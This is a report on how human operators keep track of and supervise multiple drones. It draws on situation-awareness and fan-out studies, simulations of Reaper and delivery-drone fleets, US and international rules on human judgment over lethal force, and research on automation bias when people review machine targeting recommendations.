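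Lefebvre and colleagues think the straight path helped because the flags kept the same directions relative to the line of flight, while on a curved path those directions kept changing. This fits the MIT results on alignment and suggests people may not notice how much a turning picture hinders them.

Some of the people in Rabe and Hansman's second experiment were also unaware of their mistakes. Two of the pictures were perfectly symmetrical, so each target had a lookalike. People chose the lookalike 13 times, and realised in only two of those cases that there were two possible answers. The other 11 times, they picked the first place that seemed to fit, usually quickly.

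Participants clearly favoured alignment, which improved their performance, but they had no significant preference about removing the cockpit view, even though they worked faster without it. Some explained that a display they didn't use was still better than no display. The inspectors in Xu and colleagues' study similarly misjudged their own performance with headsets.

#### Studies from 2026

*FleetScape* used both tested and self-rated awareness. Its six pilots, five of them licensed, supervised simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones.

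| Average score | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Tested awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 7.67 | 6.10 | 4.83 |

All the scores fell as the fleet grew, so the pilots were right that they were losing track. But tested awareness of the drones' status fell mostly between 5 and 10 drones and then levelled off, while self-ratings kept falling. This difference may arise because the self-rating also includes how demanding the work felt. It may also be due to chance, since there were only six pilots and their results differed widely.

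One pilot said the model of the city gave more confidence to fly "without looking at the live screen". This confidence could have been misplaced, because the simulator deliberately made drones' positions on the model inaccurate when the drones lost their satellite signal. When this happened, pilots used the model only for rough positions and relied on the camera for precision. *FleetScape* had no comparison group with separate screens, so it can show how awareness changed with fleet size, but not whether the combined display was better than an ordinary control station.

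*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* compared visual displays, touch signals, and a combination of the two, with 18 participants monitoring vehicles. Participants rated their awareness higher with touch signals, alone or combined with visual displays, than with visual displays alone, and their workload did not increase. Touch is a promising way to warn someone who already has too much to look at. But the study measured awareness only with SART, a self-rating scale, so the results don't show whether participants knew more about the hazards or just felt less likely to miss one.

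In the 2021 experiment, the clearest recent test of a shared picture, pairs of students with one large screen answered more factual questions correctly. But the experiment tested whether two people benefit from seeing the same information, not whether one person learns more from a merged display.

### What a decisive test would measure

Most of these results come from people who are not drone operators. Rabe and Hansman's participants were mainly students. Two were Air Force test pilots, but none had experience operating unmanned surveillance aircraft. Experienced sensor operators may convert directions so easily that alignment saves them less time. Alignment could even slow them down at first, because years of practice have taught them to expect the camera's heading at the top. But experienced operators also get tired and handle radio calls and chat, so an aid that saves attention may help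 them more than it helps a rested student with one simple mission.

The trials were also much shorter than real missions. An orbit of 3 minutes and 12 seconds can't show how well a display works in the fifth hour of watching a house. The scenes were easier too. Vehicles in the MIT simulator never disappeared behind buildings or under trees, and the hunters wore bright orange. A realistic test would include long quiet periods, because a display that helps someone search actively might not help an operator whose attention has drifted.

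A decisive experiment would give working crews the same missions and data on separate displays and on displays registered together, each with and without matching directions. This would show whether registration helps beyond the effect of alignment. Wrong targets are rare but serious errors, so researchers would need about 280 independent trials with each type of display being compared to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 4.4 to 0.7 per cent. That is roughly twice as many trials as in experiment 3.

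The probes should cover all three of Endsley's levels, for example by asking where the patrol is, whether the approaching vehicle can see it, and what will block the camera next. Existing experiments mostly tested whether people could find things and name directions. The people who misjudged the vehicles in Uruzgan also misunderstood the scene, and they could not have learned who was inside by turning the video to face north.

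Operators should also say how sure they are of each answer. About nine in ten of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence should be right. If a new display raises confidence to 90 per cent but only seven in ten answers are right, it has made the operator overconfident, even if slightly more answers are right than before.

Finally, the researchers should put errors into the data, such as a label on the wrong building, a symbol that is ten minutes old or a truck that appears twice, and measure how long crews take to notice them. Critics of the unified picture predict that crews will take longer on a merged display because everything on it looks consistent. Display designers can argue that crews will notice sooner, since a misplaced label is easier to spot beside the real building.

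## How many aircraft can one person follow?

An operator who saves a few seconds with a better display might use them to follow a second aircraft. But each extra aircraft adds a video, a route on the map and a set of messages to combine, unless software does that work. Supporters of the four remedies therefore disagree about how many aircraft one person can follow. Display designers hope that well-matched views will let people switch quickly between more drones. Advocates of data fusion would not show the operator most of the views. Researchers who study crews would share several aircraft among several people, so that someone is free to take over a drone in trouble. Sceptics doubt that a person who sees only a summary of twenty flights is really following any of them.

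### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can manage at once. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich worked out a way to estimate it for people controlling several robots. Their method uses neglect time, which is how long a drone can do useful work without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions.

Suppose a drone can search alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to four other drones for 15 seconds each, and then return to the first one just as it runs out of instructions. That makes five drones:

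fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5

This assumes that the operator can start work on each drone immediately. Because of the switching cost, the operator first has to work out where the drone is and what it was doing. If this takes 10 seconds, each visit lasts 25 seconds and fan-out falls to

60 ÷ 25 + 1 = 3.4

or three whole aircraft. A display that halved the 10 seconds would raise fan-out to 4. Software that let each drone work alone for two minutes would raise it to 5.8, even with the old display. In this example, automation helps more than a better display, and the gap widens as drones become able to work alone for longer.

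### Drones that wait

The simple formula also assumes that operators always know which drone needs them. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected this in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) by adding the time that drones spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait while the operator gets oriented and makes a decision, or while the operator deals with other drones. It may also wait because the operator has lost awareness of it and hasn't noticed that it needs attention. If each drone in the example waits another 20 seconds for this last reason, fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 45 + 1, or 2.3.

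In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, waiting times reduced the predicted number of aircraft one operator could handle by up to 67 per cent, and lost awareness was the largest cause. Even when the drones were so automated that the operator stepped in only for exceptions, lost awareness cut the prediction by 36 per cent.

A waiting drone doesn't necessarily take up the operator's time, because the operator may be helping another one. The corrected formula therefore estimates how many drones one person can keep doing useful work. One person may be able to safely keep more than that in the air.

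#### One pilot with five Reapers

A NASA simulation shows this difference between safe and useful flight. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues asked 15 active-duty drone pilots to fly one, three and five simulated Reapers in turn, for 40 minutes each. The pilots sent the aircraft to circle over marked areas for four or five minutes at a time. They also had to avoid other air traffic, answer chat messages and carry out two urgent camera tasks.

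| Average result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 2.94 | 9.31 | 12.69 |
| Missions per aircraft | 2.94 | 3.10 | 2.54 |
| Extra time circling after the mission was over | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time before sending an aircraft back to its route after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Failures to keep a safe distance | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |

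Pilots kept a safe distance in 99 per cent of the planned conflicts. A slow response caused only one of the three failures. In the other two, the pilot avoided the traffic but turned back to the route too soon.

However, each extra aircraft added fewer missions as the total grew. Going from one aircraft to three added about 3.2 missions per extra aircraft, while going from three to five added only 1.7. With five, an aircraft that had finished its task kept circling for more than three and a half minutes because the pilot was busy elsewhere or hadn't noticed that the time was up.

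These figures allow a rough check of the corrected formula. If the neglect time is the four and a half minutes of an average mission, and the extra circling time is the sum of interaction and waiting, fan-out comes out as follows:

- with the 16 seconds measured for one aircraft, about 18
- with the 76 seconds measured for three, 4.6
- with the 214 seconds measured for five, 2.3

The calculation leaves out the flights between areas, which would raise the results, and the pilots' other duties, which would lower them. Still, it shows that a test with one aircraft can't predict how many a person can manage, because aircraft wait longer as the operator takes on more of them. By this calculation, an operator could manage three aircraft with the delays measured for three, but not five with the delays measured for five. The pilots similarly said that about three was the most they could comfortably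 manage.

Alerts explain much of the difference between safety and efficiency. A sound warned the pilots about traffic, but they got no alert when a conflict was over or a mission's time was up. Alerts worked less well when two aircraft had conflicts at once. Pilots could see the full traffic warning for only one aircraft at a time. They took about 17 seconds to move that aircraft out of the way and about 30 seconds to move the other, which they sometimes didn't know was in danger until a more urgent alarm sounded.

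The pilots wanted the display to switch automatically to the aircraft in danger. They also wanted to program routes and circling times in advance, which would have lengthened the neglect time. About 70 per cent said they would be comfortable with automatic avoidance when a threat needed immediate action.

### Following live video

An operator watching for a man to leave a house has almost no neglect time. If the man can get out of sight in five seconds and each look at the screen takes 15 seconds, fan-out is 5 ÷ 15 + 1, or 1.3. This is why the Air Force's station for one pilot and four aircraft still needs four sensor operators.

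Software can change this job by scanning the videos and alerting the operator only when it detects something. *FleetScape* found that people's knowledge of their drones' status fell sharply between five drones and ten, so an operator may also need help deciding where to look. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* describes an attempt to give that help. One person supervised six simulated drones searching a town for 18 to 20 missing people. Image-recognition software flagged possible people, and the operator accepted or rejected each detection. When the software's confidence was high, the drone stopped until the operator responded, so slow responses delayed the search.

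The adviser ranked the operator's possible actions and displayed up to three. It might suggest checking a sighting, freeing a stuck drone or changing the confidence level at which the software raised an alert. To train it, the researchers recorded people doing the search without advice and varied these recordings in the simulator to produce about 1,000 artificial ones. A program learned from the artificial recordings to predict the long-term effect of each action.

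With advice, operators found 20 per cent more people and the drones searched 26 per cent more of the area. Operators also changed the search settings three times as often, mostly because the adviser suggested it. They rated their workload about the same, at 57.5 out of 100 with advice and 58.9 without.

The evidence for the larger area (p = 0.002) is stronger than the evidence for finding more people (p = 0.04). Both p-values come from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would double the second p-value to 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

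The experiment didn't probe operators' awareness, so it can't show whether they understood the search better or just followed good suggestions. Operators estimated that they could manage 7.5 drones with the adviser and 6.8 without it, but nobody tried more than six. The adviser also couldn't interpret intelligence messages about where the missing people might be, so an operator who did only what it suggested would have ignored the best clues.

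### Supervising deliveries

Delivery drones need much less attention because nobody has to interpret their video during a normal flight. At Wing, a delivery company owned by Alphabet, software assigns the orders and flies the routes. The pilot mainly watches for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and can pause the system so that no more drones take off.

In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) from Oregon State University observed six Wing pilots supervising large drone fleets in simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each pilot did two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first, three pilots supervised drones from 10 bases and three supervised about as many drones from 24 bases. In the second, all six supervised many more drones from 24 bases.

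Each hour had six ten-minute parts, three of them uneventful. In the other three, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two did, and finally the weather became too bad for deliveries. The pilots wore eye-tracking glasses and sensors that measured signs of workload, such as heart rate, breathing and muscle activity.

| | 10 bases, fewer drones | 24 bases, fewer drones | 24 bases, more drones |
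|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Most drones in the air at once | 33 | 32 | 96 |
| Viewing time on the map of crewed aircraft | 53% | 55% | 60% |
| Viewing time on the display of Wing's drones | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Viewing time on the weather report | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Estimated workload (overload starts at 60) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Correct answers to awareness probes | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

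Workload hardly changed when the number of drones more than doubled. A computer model had predicted workload scores of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, both well within the overload range.

The eye-tracking data help to explain why. With the larger fleet, pilots spent slightly less of their time looking at the display of their own drones. On average, each pilot looked at it for less than ten minutes of the hour, or about 7.5 seconds for each of the 76 drones. The pilots could do their job without following each drone because they watched one shared airspace and one weather report, and neither became harder to read when more drones took off.

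The pause command also works on the whole fleet at once. If 76 drones each needed 15 seconds of individual attention, the pilot would take 19 minutes to deal with them all. Fan-out assumes that drones need help at different times, but a storm can affect all of them together. Pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but they very rarely have to, and the researchers left this command out of the experiment.

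#### What the probes tested

A score above 92 per cent seems to show that the pilots had an excellent picture of the scene. The three questions, which the researchers repeated in every ten-minute part, tested something narrower:

- which crewed aircraft in the outer ring of the map was the most erratic
- whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes
- whether the pilot expected the system's "operability" to change in the next two minutes

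None of the three questions covered where a drone was, what lay below it or which drones were closest to an approaching aircraft. Adams and colleagues deliberately left out questions about perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Two of the questions were really about whether the pilot expected deliveries to stop or restart.

Someone who knew very little could also have scored well. If no planned encounter was on the map, any aircraft counted as a correct answer to the first question. This often applied even in the part with one approaching aircraft, because that aircraft appeared on average 28 seconds after the question. The right answer to the other two questions was "no" in every part except the last, where "no" was right only if the pilot had already paused deliveries. A person who named any aircraft and always said "no" would therefore have got 14 or 15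 of the 18 questions right, or about 80 per cent.

The last part was a better test because the pilots had to notice a change. A little over two minutes in, the new weather report appeared as changed text in a corner of the left-hand screen. In the first session, four of the six pilots gave a wrong answer more than two minutes later, and three were still wrong after more than five minutes. Adams and colleagues think these pilots probably hadn't noticed the new report.

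These mistakes happened with about 30 drones in the air. The pilots did much better in the second session with the larger fleet, probably because they had learned to expect bad weather. The number of drones was therefore not the main problem. The pilots missed a silent change on a screen they rarely looked at, and an audible alert might have prevented this.

Wing could reasonably reply that the questions match the pilot's job. If the pilot only has to decide whether to pause deliveries, keeping track of drone 43's position is a waste of attention. By Endsley's definition, a team member needs only the awareness that their own job requires. The experiment suggests that one pilot can make this decision for a large fleet, at least when the pilot notices the reason to pause. It doesn't show that one person can follow 96 aircraft the way a Reaper crew follows one.

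Adams and colleagues go further, claiming that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that pilots perform worse with more drones. But the experiment had only six pilots, and all saw the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice. The researchers also chose conditions they expected to make little difference, so they could later compare them with harder ones. The theory may still hold for drones that need individual attention, as the NASA simulation suggests.

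### Practice and US rules in December 2026

Delivery companies have moved towards more drones per pilot, though more slowly than one might expect from the Wing experiment. Mims (2019) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Flytrex, another delivery company, had one person for each drone. Its chief executive expected one person to supervise a dozen drones eventually, but thought that for at least ten years a human would have to pay attention throughout every flight.

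Seven years later, a Flytrex pilot near Dallas watches up to 10 drones at once, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review. The pilot doesn't normally steer the drones but must be ready to take control of one, and once brought a drone back when the wind rose seconds after take-off. If a gust affected all 10 and each needed 15 seconds of attention, the pilot would take more than two minutes to get to the last one.

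The ordinary US rules for small drones, Part 107, still allow each pilot to fly only one at a time. A pilot can apply to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a waiver, according to the FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions*. The agency justified the limit by calling a crew member's duties "concentration-intensive", according to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. The phrase describes following live video well, but it fits the work of Wing's pilots less well.

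A waiver of the one-drone limit isn't enough to run a delivery business. Under *14 C.F.R. § 107.205*, the FAA can't waive the requirement to keep a drone in sight if it is carrying other people's goods for payment. Companies that deliver beyond the pilot's sight therefore need approval under other rules, such as those for air carriers.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules that would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal sets no general figure for how many drones one person may fly. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the agency would judge each plan to fly several drones individually. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline.

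This seems sensible, because a single limit would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. But the agency would need good evidence about each system, and a high score on questions like Wing's would not be enough.

The proposal also assumes that the drones will operate mostly on their own. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the agency's view that supervisors of such flights should not need a pilot's certificate, because greater autonomy is changing the pilot's role. Yet the Wing pilots spent most of their time judging what crewed aircraft were doing, which is a pilot's skill.

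Their map also showed only aircraft that broadcast their positions. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to drones in some places. Ryan notes that government auditors have since found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A person supervising 76 drones can't use the map to keep them clear of an aircraft it doesn't show, and the pilot of that aircraft may struggle to see a small drone in time.

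### Directing drones from a fighter

Fighter pilots directing drones will have a harder job than delivery pilots because they also have to fly their own aircraft. The US Air Force has ordered two types of jet-powered drone, the FQ-42 and the FQ-44, to accompany its fighters. It calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the first should enter service around the end of the decade and that the Air Force plans to have at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots are due to be the first to direct them from the air.

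The number of drones per pilot is still unclear. Past proposals range from three to eight for each fighter. Fan-out shows how independent the drones would have to be. Suppose that flying and fighting take 70 per cent of the pilot's attention, which is a guess, and that each contact with a drone takes 15 seconds. The pilot has 30 per cent of the time left, so the number of drones is

0.3 × (neglect time ÷ 15 + 1)

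With a neglect time of 60 seconds, this gives 1.5 drones. To direct three, the pilot would need to be able to ignore each one for two and a quarter minutes at a time. Directing eight would require nearly six and a half minutes, or almost 11 if the pilot also needs 10 seconds to rebuild the context each time they return to a drone. Ignoring drones for that long may be easy on the way to a target, but in air combat the situation can change completely in much less time, and all the drones may need new orders at once.

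Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, said at a conference on 1 December 2026 that the mental load on operators was already overwhelming them and that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He proposed hiding the complexity, as a phone does, so that the pilot faces a few intuitive decisions about where to go and what to shoot.

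Delivery companies have already done something similar by reducing the pilot's main choice to whether to pause. This works because pausing is nearly always safe, so a pilot who is unsure can stop the deliveries and investigate. A fighter pilot deciding whether to fire has no equally safe default. Waiting may get a friendly pilot killed, and firing at the wrong aircraft can't be undone. The pilot also has only seconds to look at the evidence, and simplifying the choice on the screen makes the pilot depend more on the software having identified the target correctly.

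## What a human supervisor must know to oversee drones

A fighter pilot who relies on software to identify targets still makes the final decision to fire. But Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of the US Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation.

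Suppose software recommends a strike on a van because the van delivered rockets that morning. The supervisor has to perceive the van and anyone near it. To understand the scene, they need to know why the software connects this van with the rockets. A camera may have followed the van from the launch site, or the software may have matched two white vans seen an hour apart. The supervisor also has to anticipate where the van will be when the missile arrives. If the missile takes 40 seconds and the van is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, the van will be about 550 metres farther on, perhaps beside a market.

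A supervisor who sees only a symbol marked "rocket supply, 92%" can't judge any of this. They can decide whether to trust the software, but the screen doesn't help them make that decision.

It also matters what happens if the supervisor does nothing. Under management by consent, the software acts only after someone approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless someone vetoes the action in time. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which one person controlled several simulated vehicles during a search for targets. Management by consent worked better than management by exception or manual control.

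### What the rules require now

The main US rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to the automatic functions of remotely operated armed drones as well as to weapons that select their own targets.

There is no agreement on what level is appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 US statement that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. This is reasonable up to a point, since the crew of a gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship has far less time than the crew of a drone watching a house. US policy doesn't require a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating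 Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted this about the 2012 version, and the 2023 version didn't change it.

The directive is more specific about the weapon than about the target. It requires the interface to show the system's status, make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the machine, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A screen that read "camera working, missile ready, target tracked" would largely meet these requirements without showing how old the evidence was or whether anyone had looked for civilians. The directive also calls for data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, but finding a mistake in a later audit doesn't help the supervisor during the operation.

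The interface and policy rules limit the use of old information only indirectly, by requiring a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator again. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Under this requirement, it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If it may, the original approval would extend to vehicles that the commander never saw.

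#### What the directive leaves out

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to unarmed drones or to automated systems that aren't weapons. This is a large gap for the operations described in this report, where an unarmed drone and a shared map may be the approver's only sources of information. The directive covers a targeting function built into a weapon, but it may not cover a separate program that recommends targets to a headquarters. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it also doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

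The 2023 directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but Oliverio still cited the 2023 directive as the rule two weeks later, and it appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so outsiders may never see all of the new rules.

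The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. That helps when a drone drifts off course, but monitoring the outcome of a strike comes too late, and the definition doesn't cover the evidence a person should see beforehand. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a hasty revision could cut testing or curtail operators' judgment. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force.

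Limits set by software companies matter less than before. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that since January 2026 the Pentagon has wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This makes the government's own rules more important, but it has followed them unevenly. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by congressional auditors on projects that included target-recognition weapons. Officials admitted that projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

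#### The UN talks and the Red Cross

International rules are even less developed. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty. The treaty's 2026 Review Conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on rules. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result.

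Earlier drafts from these talks used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which has the same weakness as the American wording. A government could accept the phrase and still give its supervisors only symbols on a map.

In a position published in May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons effectively, intervene in time and switch them off. The recommended limits would do more for situation awareness than the American directive does, because a supervisor can know far more about what happens in one valley over an hour than in a province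 over a week. The position doesn't list what the supervisor should see.

The clearest duty to know something comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and Directive 3000.09 requires operators to follow the law of war. How much they must check therefore depends largely on what counts as "feasible". An army that builds a system with 90 seconds for each target could argue that no further checks were feasible in that time.

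### Five conditions that can be tested

None of these texts gives a tester much to measure. The following conditions are one way to make "judgment" specific enough for a supervisor and a control station to pass or fail:

| Condition | What the supervisor should be able to do in a test |
|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | Open the video or report behind a recommendation from the approval screen |
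| Age and source | Say when each piece of evidence dates from, where it came from and how many separate sources there are |
| Time to check | Finish the full check before the decision is due, even at the busiest planned rate |
| Knowledge of what the system can't see | Mark the ground no sensor has covered, and name the things the detector often misses |
| Power to stop | Halt the action up to a known moment, without asking anyone's permission |

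A supervisor can miscount sources because copies of one report can look like separate reports, making a sighting seem confirmed when it isn't. To check for this, a tester could enter the same sighting through two programs and ask the supervisor how many people saw the target.

Supervisors probably fail the fourth condition most often. A screen full of detections leads them to ask about what was detected, but nothing on it reminds them to ask about the courtyard behind the wall, or about children if the software was trained only to find vehicles. The White House memorandum orders training on the limitations of AI. That could help, but a supervisor watching the van also needs specific facts, such as that this camera lost sight of it for four minutes under a bridge.

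A supervisor's power to stop a strike depends on both technical limits and social pressure. A crew can sometimes steer a laser-guided missile away from its target during part of its flight, but after that a veto is useless. A supervisor who is able to stop a strike may also be afraid to do it. If superiors count every delayed strike and never look for wrongly approved ones, supervisors will learn to approve. In a laboratory flight task from 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when the experimenters held them accountable for overall performance or accuracy. Holding supervisors accountable for accuracy only makes sense if the other four conditions are also met.

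### Forty approvals an hour

The time condition is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Suppose software sends one supervisor 40 recommendations an hour. That leaves

3,600 seconds ÷ 40 = 90 seconds each

If a proper check takes two minutes, the supervisor can do only 30 of the 40 checks needed each hour. All 40 would take 80 minutes.

If the supervisor fully checks every recommendation, the queue grows by ten an hour. After four hours, 40 are waiting, and a new one won't reach the front for 80 minutes. To keep up, the supervisor could fully check 29 recommendations an hour and give the other 11 a ten-second glance. Over an eight-hour shift, 88 decisions would get only a glance, which adds almost nothing. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, about nine of those 88 would be wrong.

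If a supervisor had more cases than they could review, the excess strikes would go ahead unexamined under management by exception. Under management by consent, they would wait for approval, and some targets would be missed.

Even 30 an hour is too many in practice, because recommendations don't arrive at neat two-minute intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly two minutes, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

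wait = (share of time busy × 2 minutes) ÷ (2 × share of time free)

| Recommendations per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 29 minutes |

At 24 cases an hour, the average case is six minutes old when its check ends. In that time, a van driving at 30 kilometres an hour would travel three kilometres. Even without breaks or radio calls, a supervisor might only just cope with 20 cases an hour, half of what the software sends. These delays are separate from the limits on fan-out, since they could occur even if every recommendation came from a single drone.

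The two-minute figure is an assumption. A supervisor may need 15 seconds for a parked howitzer in an open field and an hour of watching for a man on a motorcycle. To set a limit, an army would have to time its own supervisors on realistic cases, including difficult ones.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Even when they have enough time and evidence, people may go along with a machine that is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to act on bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it.

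Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in 1999. Students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right. Students who had it missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it missed only 3 per cent. When the computer recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the other instruments were correct and contradicted it.

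That experiment is old, and it tested students in a simple simulator, not trained crews. A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues resembled a drone strike much more closely. Participants saw a quick series of aerial pictures, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it showed enemies or allies and choose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer.

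The robot's advice was random, and the experimenters had warned participants that it could be wrong. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants still changed their minds in about two thirds of cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on first answers to about 50 per cent on final ones.

In 70 of every 100 disagreements, the person was right and the robot's advice was bad. If people are equally likely to give way whether or not they were right, about 47 of those 70 people accept the bad advice. In the other 30 disagreements, the advice was good, and about 10 people reject it. Only 43 of the 100 final answers are correct, and almost five times as many mistakes come from accepting bad advice as from rejecting good advice.

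However, Holbrook's participants could not look at the picture again and had only a fading memory of it. Deferring to a second opinion is more reasonable when your own is little better than a guess. The study is strong evidence about supervisors who fail the first of the five conditions. People who could reopen the marked picture might have kept their original judgment far more often.

#### Rejecting good advice

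Trusting software too little can do as much damage as trusting it too much. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes often stopped using it, even when it was more accurate than they were. A supervisor who rejects a correct warning about a rocket launcher may leave a town under fire, and one who rejects a picture of a person during a rescue mission may miss the lost hiker.

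Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both aversion to AI and over-trust in it in a 2024 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make supervisors more likely to over-trust AI, which is a problem for an armed force that plans to train many people quickly.

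In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. If supervisors behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of the software's mistakes as the software improves and mistakes become rarer.

#### A missile battery in 2003

Trained crews can also make these mistakes. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. British investigators found that the crew had about one minute to decide, had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider view of the situation. If they had waited, the computer would probably have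 reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew had formal authority over the launch but failed to meet at least three of the five conditions.

#### Measuring what the supervisor adds

An approval is a judgment of the supervisor's own only if it depends on whether the recommendation is right. This can be measured. Suppose 90 of every 100 recommendations are correct, and compare four supervisors:

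| Supervisor | Correct ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Share of approved ones that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Barely checks | 98% | 95% | 90.3% |
| Checks well | 95% | 30% | 96.6% |
| Distrusts the software | 60% | 30% | 94.7% |

The second supervisor rejects a few recommendations every day and looks diligent in the records, but improves the result by only 0.3 percentage points. The fourth stops as many wrong strikes as the third, but also rejects 36 correct recommendations. A single accuracy score or a count of vetoes would not show these differences.

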